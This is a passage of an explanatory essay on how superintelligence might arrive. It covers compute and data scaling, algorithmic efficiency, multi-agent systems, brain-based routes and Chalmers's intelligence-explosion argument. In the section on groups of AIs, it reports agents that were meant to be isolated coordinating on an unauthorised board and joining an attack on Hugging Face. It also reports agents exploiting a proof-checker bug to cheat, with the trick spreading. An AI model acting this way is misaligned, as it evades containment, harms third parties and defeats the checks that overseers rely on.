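| Spending stops growing after five years | 100,000 | about 100 million |
| All growth stops after five years | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Even the rounding matters. Without it, the ten-year figures would be 32 billion instead of ten billion, and 3.4 million instead of one million.

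How much a halt after five years would limit AI ability depends on how ability responds to compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute, stopping after five years still gives half of the ten-year gain. If ability grows in proportion to compute, stopping then gives a hundred-thousandth of the ten-year gain. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. They also warn that more advanced AIs may each need far more compute to run, which would use up some of the gain.

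The top row can't be a realistic forecast for the full decade, because it would require too much spending. According to *AI scaling*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as the calculation assumes, they would reach about $4 trillion a year after five years and $380 trillion after ten, which is several times the world's annual output. Even $4 trillion a year is hard to imagine a single company spending, though perhaps not impossible if its AIs were doing a large share of the world's work.

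### Money, chips and power

Compute has so far grown at least as fast as the calculation assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four things that could stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and a "latency wall". The latency wall exists because some training steps have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten the wait. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so growth of about threefold a year from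 then would be enough. Such a run would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which The Decoder compares to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Power and chips looked like the tightest limits. The study estimated that a training run supplied by local power could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and one spread over several regions 2 to 45 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later Epoch estimate that, if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Because 9 gigawatts exceeds the earlier study's estimate for one location, the owner would probably have to split the supercomputer between sites. In the earlier study, the bottlenecks for chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one unit. Genewein and colleagues add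 that as systems grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, and matches the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's total above the equivalent of 15 million H100s, drawing more than 10 gigawatts. The industry already has the "tens of billions of dollars" that Amodei named and millions of chips, though not all in one place. The machine he described hasn't clearly arrived, but this is only mild evidence against him, since 2027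 hasn't begun and companies don't devote all their chips to training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each take about a third of AI's power.

Money may run short before electricity does. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Further growth would then depend on lenders and investors. Demand doesn't seem to be the problem, since Epoch AI estimated in May that customers' demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If customers pay enough for each generation of models to finance the next, spending can continue until it reaches a physical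 limit.

### Whether growth will slow from 2027

Ord expects scaling to contribute noticeably less from 2027 onwards. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, he argues that past growth came partly from companies spending more each year and moving existing chip capacity from other uses to AI, neither of which can continue indefinitely. New factories take years to build, so once AI has taken over most of the suitable capacity, growth has to slow to the pace at which new ones can be built.

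Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of chips. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute. Suppose their share was 25 per cent, and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Their share would then rise to 40 per cent in 2026, 64 per cent in 2027 and just over 100 per cent in 2028, so their growth has to slow before then unless chip production speeds up. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also expects a world compute bottleneck in about 2028.

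Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examines investment, data, hardware and energy, and concludes that exponential growth will likely continue in all of them to 2030. It gives three credible ways this forecast could be wrong: investors or regulators could change course, chips or energy could run short, or the automation of AI research could change how companies make progress. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown soon. It argues that the next steps would cost hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, so investors will prefer to build in stages and check the returns before committing more. Bigger projects also take longer to complete.

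These positions are closer than they look, because much of Epoch's optimistic case concerns what is feasible. Ord's list of common mistakes includes treating what "could" happen as a forecast of what "will" happen. The physical limits leave room for several more years of rapid growth, but someone still has to pay for it. The share calculation suggests that growth in the leading companies' compute will fall towards 2.5-fold a year around 2028. That is much slower than fivefold, but it would still multiply their compute by nearly 100 in five years.

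How much a slowdown in compute growth would delay superintelligence depends on whether finding better algorithms takes more compute. A reply to Ord, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, assumes that it doesn't. Under that assumption, if investment stays constant as a share of the economy, algorithms still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a much closer link, so in its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AIs can complete.

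If physical compute slows from quadrupling every year to doubling, its growth rate halves. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year if algorithms keep their threefold pace, but only about 3.5-fold if their growth rate also halves. The paper tested its theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In each family, the logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was the same in both. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it is little evidence on whether researchers with fewer chips would find fewer improvements.

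Ord's forecast shows that a slowdown still leaves the timing very uncertain. He gives even odds that AI capable of taking over the world and doubling the pace of science will exist by 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. He couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

### Running out of text

More compute is of limited use without more training data. The Chinchilla experiments showed that a smaller model trained on more text could beat larger models trained on too little. The resulting rule of thumb is about twenty fragments of text for every parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter per fragment, so under this rule compute grows with the square of the amount of text, and four times the compute requires twice the text. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion fragments. The carefully filtered collections that Genewein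 and colleagues cite reach about three trillion.

They expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. Ord points out that each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what already exists. Images and video could extend the supply, though people don't produce those fast enough either.

Companies therefore want models to produce their own training data, but naive attempts fail. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output stopped improving and even got worse, because each generation copied the last one's errors. Training on model output works better when some process first improves that output beyond what the model would normally produce. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a clear example. Its neural network guided a search through possible moves, the search found better moves than the network would have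 chosen alone, and training on those moves improved the network. It reached superhuman play without training on any human games. For language models, the equivalent is to let a model think for a long time, keep the best answers and train the next model to give them immediately. Several research groups have reported success with such methods, but Genewein and colleagues treat how far they can improve models as an open question.

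Reinforcement learning has the strongest evidence behind it, because it already accounts for much of the recent progress. Models can train on an almost unlimited number of mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, this kind of training on artificial tasks and curated data has begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests how capable it can make a model in mathematics, although a human mathematician guided that project.

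Reinforcement learning teaches a model slowly because it may give feedback only once, at the end of a very long attempt, whereas pretraining corrects the model after every fragment of text. Ord estimates that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training this way. Companies could at first make up for this by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If the two now use similar amounts, most of the easy growth from this shift is over, which fits Ord's expectation of a slowdown from 2027.

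It also needs answers that a program can check. In Ord's example, an AI learning by the same method to run a café profitably would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Simulations might help, but only with things people know how to simulate accurately. So the shortage of text probably won't stop progress in mathematics and programming, but it could matter a great deal for management, politics or laboratory biology, which a superintelligence also has to be good at.

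### Whether ability stops at human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, argues that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees. The two men's brains are nearly identical in size and design, but people misjudge the scale and imagine them at opposite ends. An AI that had improved from the level of a mouse to that of the village idiot would therefore need to improve very little more to pass Einstein.

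Alexander makes a similar argument from experience. He says that in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that going from expert to genius should take less time because the distance is smaller. He cites chess and Go, in which he says only a few years passed between the first wins against professionals and the defeat of every human. Go fits this well, since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat its first professional in 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. Chess is a weaker example, because nine years passed between a program's first tournament win against a grandmaster, in 1988, and Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Progress through the whole range of human ability took about thirty years, as a program first entered a human tournament in 1967.

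Language models don't fit well with the idea that the range of human ability is narrow. In March 2023, GPT-4 could already write prose and answer exam questions better than many adults. More than three and a half years later, its successors still don't beat people at virtually everything. If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, a several-thousandfold increase has not been enough to take models across a range that is supposed to be narrow.

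Yudkowsky's picture could still be right if it applies to each skill separately. AI has improved extremely quickly at mathematics but slowly at writing. Alexander warns that AIs may beat experts by being "massively superhuman in some ways but idiots in others", and that true genius requires a whole bundle of skills. Superintelligence can't arrive until the slowest of these skills has developed, so fast progress in chess or mathematics is little help in predicting the date.

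The scaling argument can hold even if the human range is wide, as long as ability keeps rising beyond it. Chess and Go support this, since programs kept improving long after they had beaten every human. But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can always get more practice by playing itself. A model that learns from human writing has less to learn from, and Alexander notes that there is less training data at the top of the human range than at the bottom.

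The objective of predicting human text doesn't cap a model's ability at human level. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to work out what the researchers learned only by running the experiment. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore take abilities that the people who wrote it lacked. It is uncertain whether real training gets anywhere near that, because such passages are rare and a model can reduce its loss more easily by improving on other text.

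Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Models trained on human writing inherit concepts such as force and causality, and may be unable to form comparable new ones from raw data. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge, and think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at that scale.

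The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether this barrier exists. Ord said in July that AIs had proved hard statements but hadn't yet invented a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. The Riemann hypothesis, which was proved later, was a problem posed in 1859. If the barrier is real, a single system might stay near human level in its ability to form ideas and be superhuman mainly in speed and memory. Overcoming the barrier would mean testing new concepts against the physical world, and more computing power doesn't speed up chemical reactions or processes in living cells.

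## Reaching it by new algorithms, groups of AIs or enhanced brains

A company that can't get more chips can still train a better model if its researchers find better methods or better data. Estimates of how much compute this saves range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. They differ so much partly because the evidence is poor and partly because they measure different things.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

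Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law in which efficiency grows at a constant rate. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew roughly threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

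That model falsely assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given moment. One of the researchers behind it accepts this in Epoch AI's opinion essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and cites a critic's calculation that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Most benchmarks are also useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale that rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between them changes.

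To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they wrote capability as *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation were built the same way but differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same capability a year later therefore takes a ln(compute) lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which is equivalent to using about one sixth of the compute.

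The weak point is *k*. If compute seems to help little, the formula attributes the observed improvement to better methods. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range across the three generations is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a dozen score levels on a combined benchmark, the paper tracks how the least training compute that any model had used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. Declines at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so it is hard to put much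 trust in either number. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

On the website LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared in full, a commenter objected that the result depended heavily on two models whose developers had supposedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. Later models could therefore easily beat them on efficiency. Removing both models cut the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections remain unanswered: developers may tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do much of their computing while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. The commenter still expected a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year in one test case, and MIRI's author also thought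 that quite likely.

### Cheaper old abilities and new ones

MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how fast an ability gets cheaper once some model has it. That rate affects how soon a small company or a poor country could copy a dangerous model. The arrival date of superintelligence depends instead on how fast developers achieve abilities that no model has yet, and that progress may be much slower.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the larger model BERT for 3 per cent of the training compute. But BERT had to exist first, and nobody has a superintelligence to distil, so catch-up rates shouldn't be used to calculate the effective compute of frontier models.

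Prices can mislead in the same way. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms account for only about threefold of that, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model, and warns against comparing that with figures for training efficiency.

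Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a problem with the frontier figures too, in experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, and others in the literature by less than another factor of 10. The trend Ho and colleagues measured in 2024 implied a 22,000-fold reduction.

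Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level. The advantage keeps growing as models get bigger. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing text against parameters together account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to training runs of 10²³.

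Much of what people call algorithmic progress may have come from building ever larger models with two old ideas, in which case it would slow down if compute did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only once there is enough compute to use them, so ability on a fixed stock of chips eventually stagnates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also credits frontier progress mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. It adds that developers' private methods differ by up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same ability.

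Epoch AI's essay only partly agrees. A gain of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. But scale alone can't explain why models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The essay attributes a large share of the gains to better data, such as carefully filtered text and exercises generated by other models. Its best guess is still about tenfold a year, though it acknowledges that the writer might give a different number on another day.

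| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Fixed data and model size | About 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many benchmarks | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including better data | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |
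| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

For frontier models, threefold to tenfold seems a reasonable reading. It is less clear what happens when compute stops growing. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They calculate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year on fixed compute, so a chip shortage that stopped compute growth would roughly halve the pace of progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the effect of scale, it would slow progress even more.

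### Whether language models lack something essential

Efficiency gains are enough only if the current kind of model can reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough even for AGI. They distinguish between evolutions of those methods, such as adding better memory to a transformer, and paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or analog hardware. Large research communities are working on evolutions, which might be enough. In the mathematics of an ideal agent, most of the work can go into predicting the world, which is roughly what pretraining teaches a model to do. This gives the idea some theoretical support, though Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete.

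LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what an action would do before it is taken. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read, and he wants networks that learn from video. He has also argued that a model writing one fragment at a time must eventually go wrong. If each fragment had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error, an answer of 1,000 fragments would avoid one only about once in 23,000 attempts.

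The results of 2026 count heavily against the argument that errors pile up. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. That would have been hopeless if models couldn't notice and repair many of their own mistakes, which they do especially well when a compiler reports them. But translating code doesn't require knowing what happens to a cup when someone pushes it, so we can learn little about world models from the project. Genewein and colleagues say that models still struggle with decisions in interactive settings, though the tests they cite date from 2025.

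Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks fail unpredictably outside what their training covered, and he argues that they need to be combined with programs that follow explicit rules. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many of them with proofs that a computer could check, and warned that the others might contain errors. The manuscripts are much more than most sceptics expected of language models. The approach also looks a lot like the combination Marcus recommends, because confidence in the proofs comes from a rule-based checker. Most work, such as legal strategy or business planning, has no program that can certify the result.

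Karpathy's objection concerns continual learning. A person gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's parameters stay frozen after training, so it starts each task much like a new employee on the first day. Developers work around this with notes, searchable records and longer inputs. The Bun project suggests that these can be enough for weeks of work when everything important is in the code. They may not be enough for jobs where much of the know-how is never written down, which could be one reason Naam found AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the clear weaknesses of current models. Developments in 2026 have probably weakened this objection less than the critics' other claims.

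The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that an experiencing agent must first connect those symbols with physical reality. Many philosophers would dispute that premise. The year's proofs don't test the hypothesis, because they answer questions that people had posed. A better test would be whether mathematicians start teaching a definition that an AI invented.

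### What a missing breakthrough does to a forecast

The need for a breakthrough is often a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it also makes very early dates more plausible than a steady trend would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster trusts scaling and expects superintelligence in eight to twelve years. Another thinks that a single idea is missing and that the chance of someone finding it is 5 per cent each year. The chance that someone finds it is about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirteen or fourteen, and there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody has found it after 45 years. Developers can try the idea at once in the data centres they built for older models. If it then takes two years to produce a superintelligence, the second forecaster sees a 19 per cent chance of superintelligence within six years, earlier than the first expects it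 at all. This early chance depends on existing chips being sufficient. If the new method also needs years of construction, the second forecaster gives more probability than the first to late dates, but not to early ones.

Reasoning models are a mild real example. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models had improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, would have underestimated later progress. The statistical test behind this finding is weak, since it also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. Still, anyone who complained in mid-2024 that language models couldn't stop and think was right, and reasoning models addressed the problem within months. So a respondent to the Cybernews poll could expect AGI within five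 years and also think that it needs a breakthrough, without contradiction.

### Groups of AIs

Even if individual models stall near human level, a large group of them might not. Genewein and colleagues compare this with a research institute, which can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. AIs have some advantages over people in such a group. They can duplicate a trained specialist, and identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters. An AI chief executive could also talk directly to every worker, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

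Genewein and colleagues call the tightest kind of group a *group agent*, a term they take from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent has beliefs and aims that may differ from those of its members, as a company's can. A fully automated corporation would be an example. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a looser arrangement of many separate AI services, each doing a limited task such as designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some of them would develop new services. Together they could eventually do everything expected of a superintelligence, although no single system would be superintelligent or have long-term goals of its own. There might then be no obvious day on which superintelligence arrived.

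In experiments so far, adding agents has helped at first and then often stopped helping. If every agent can talk to every other, ten agents have 45 possible conversations and a hundred have 4,950. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested 260 combinations of models, teams and tasks, found that the number of turns grew with the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling a team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The most elaborate teams needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

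How much AIs gain from working as a group depends on the task. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance typically rose to a peak and then fell as the group grew. On logic problems it fell almost from the start, because the agents' inconsistent lines of reasoning disrupted one another. One Llama model's accuracy on these problems dropped by 27 per cent between one agent and eight. Performance fell less on questions of fact, since a larger group sometimes contributed different knowledge.

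Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If nine agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents add independent evidence. For some teams, that number has a hard ceiling, however many agents join.

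Poor cooperation causes further losses. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups in which helping another agent carried no penalty. Increasing the group from ten agents to twenty usually raised the total output of the competent models, but efficiency fell from 95 to 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 45 to 18 per cent for o3. These models were old by late 2026, and the weakness may be fixable. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models on 32 tasks, using pairs of agents that each held private information. It traced the losses to breakdowns in conversation, and a single change to the instructions recovered part of them.

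Better organisation can raise the limit too. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, attributes the poor results to the amount each agent has to read, shared work of unknown quality, and designs that break when one agent fails. Its system, which coordinates the agents through a shared workspace, beat the alternatives on four kinds of task while using less compute, and kept improving with more agents, up to 128.

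Larger groups have already formed outside the laboratory. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security test, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had organised them to do so. Breaking into a computer system probably suits a large group unusually well, because many agents can try different approaches and it is obvious when one succeeds.

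Agents that share knowledge can also spread bad habits. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others soon copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

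Cooperation also cannot speed up the steps of a project that have to happen in a fixed order. If those steps make up a tenth of the work, a hundred agents can finish the project about nine times as fast as one, and a million agents only about ten times as fast. Faster thinking would speed up those steps too, unless they consist of waiting for an experiment.

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AIs companies can run may grow about 25-fold a year. If large groups can outperform whole research fields, this route might lead from AGI to superintelligence in only a few years. The experiments don't yet justify assuming they can. A group of 128 agents is far smaller than the tens of thousands of experts in the strict definition, and most of the tests used tasks that one person could do.

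### Routes that start from brains

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses four routes besides AI: whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. An emulated scientist could then be copied and sped up like any other program. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The same year, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue and needed 1,400 terabytes to store the images. At that rate a whole brain would take well over a billion terabytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how the cells behave. Biologists have had one for a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and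 they still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

Biological enhancement is slow because people take a long time to grow up. Even a greatly enhanced child born in 2027 would be unlikely to lead a research project before about 2050. Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 or 12 IQ points if geneticists could predict intelligence very well. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues calculated that embryo selection with the predictors then available would add about 2.5 points. Some American companies already sell such screening. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could in theory have a far larger effect, but it requires making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody has done reliably.

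Brain–computer interfaces have made progress, mostly in restoring lost abilities. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor by thought. In 2023 two Californian teams turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. Bostrom doubts that implants would do much for healthy people, because they can already take in information quickly through their eyes, and understanding it is the harder part. A direct link to a powerful AI might still be useful, but most of the added ability would come from the AI.

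Networks of people have already improved, and the internet has probably made humanity as a whole more capable. But to count as a superintelligence in the strict sense, a network would need to become far better than the best present organisations. The most promising way to do that now is to add AIs to the network.

None of the forecasts in the surveys and statements of 2026 relies on one of these routes. One reason is that far more money goes into AI than into brain research. The BRAIN Initiative, the main American programme for brain research tools, had a budget of about $400 million in 2024, and Anthropic's compute bill alone is roughly a hundred times that. Enhancing people also takes decades and needs medical trials, whereas developers can test a new AI model within months.

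In 2014, Bostrom gave another reason to expect AI before brain emulation. He thought emulation was unlikely within about fifteen years because it depends on several difficult technologies that people would see coming, whereas AI might need only one missing insight. Progress in AI could eventually help the other routes too. Software already traces most of the neurons in brain scans, but an AI good enough to finish the work quickly might be close to superintelligence.

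## The argument for an intelligence explosion

On the routes described so far, people find the new methods, design the chips and organise the agents. If AIs did that work, each advance could speed up the next. This is recursive self-improvement, and it becomes an intelligence explosion if it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

Writers usually trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last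 invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote him often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

Good expected such a machine by 2000. His argument doesn't depend on when it is built, because it only concerns what happens afterwards.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's reasoning into steps that a critic can attack one at a time. David Chalmers is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. His premises are:

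1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be an AI far more intelligent still, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the others. Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

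*Premise 1.* Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer program could do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require a computer program, since engineers could build a machine that uses whatever physical processes the brain uses. The philosopher John Searle objects that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. But a system that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything, so Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

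*Premise 2* depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods of making intelligence, such as having children or emulating a brain more and more accurately, don't extend beyond the human level. Even a perfect copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning does seem to extend further, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A critic could object that humans are already at or near the highest possible intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached that limit. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they beat every human, which supports his view, at least for games.

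Premise 3 draws on Good's reasoning that the first AI more intelligent than its designers will build a better one, which will build a better one again. For the sequence to reach superintelligence, each gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place to attack the argument. If every AI can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

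Chalmers replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Turing's brain was not much different from an average one, yet he helped invent the computer. The example shows that talent matters a great deal when a field is new, but it is weaker evidence about the hundredth improvement to a mature design. Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis.

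The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a different difficulty for premise 3. Some problems are probably so hard that no algorithm can solve large cases of them efficiently, so intelligence can't keep improving at everything without limit. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) answer that an explosion only has to leave machines vastly superior to humans, which doesn't require unlimited improvement.

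Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, which is useful against Pinker's objection that no such quantity exists. It needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities then improve to the extent that they depend on it, and Chalmers leaves open how great that extent is. An AI could become an extraordinary programmer without becoming good at politics or running a laboratory. The explosion would then produce a Superhuman AI Researcher but not a superintelligence in the strict sense. However, he notes that a superb designer who is bad at politics might still design a system that is good at it.

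People often confuse the intelligence explosion with a *speed explosion*, in which the machines only get faster. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work. If AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years, but the AIs then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then six months, then three months. The doublings take four years in total, after which speed would be infinite. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, but in the real world the work gets harder. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

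### Designs, data and division of labour

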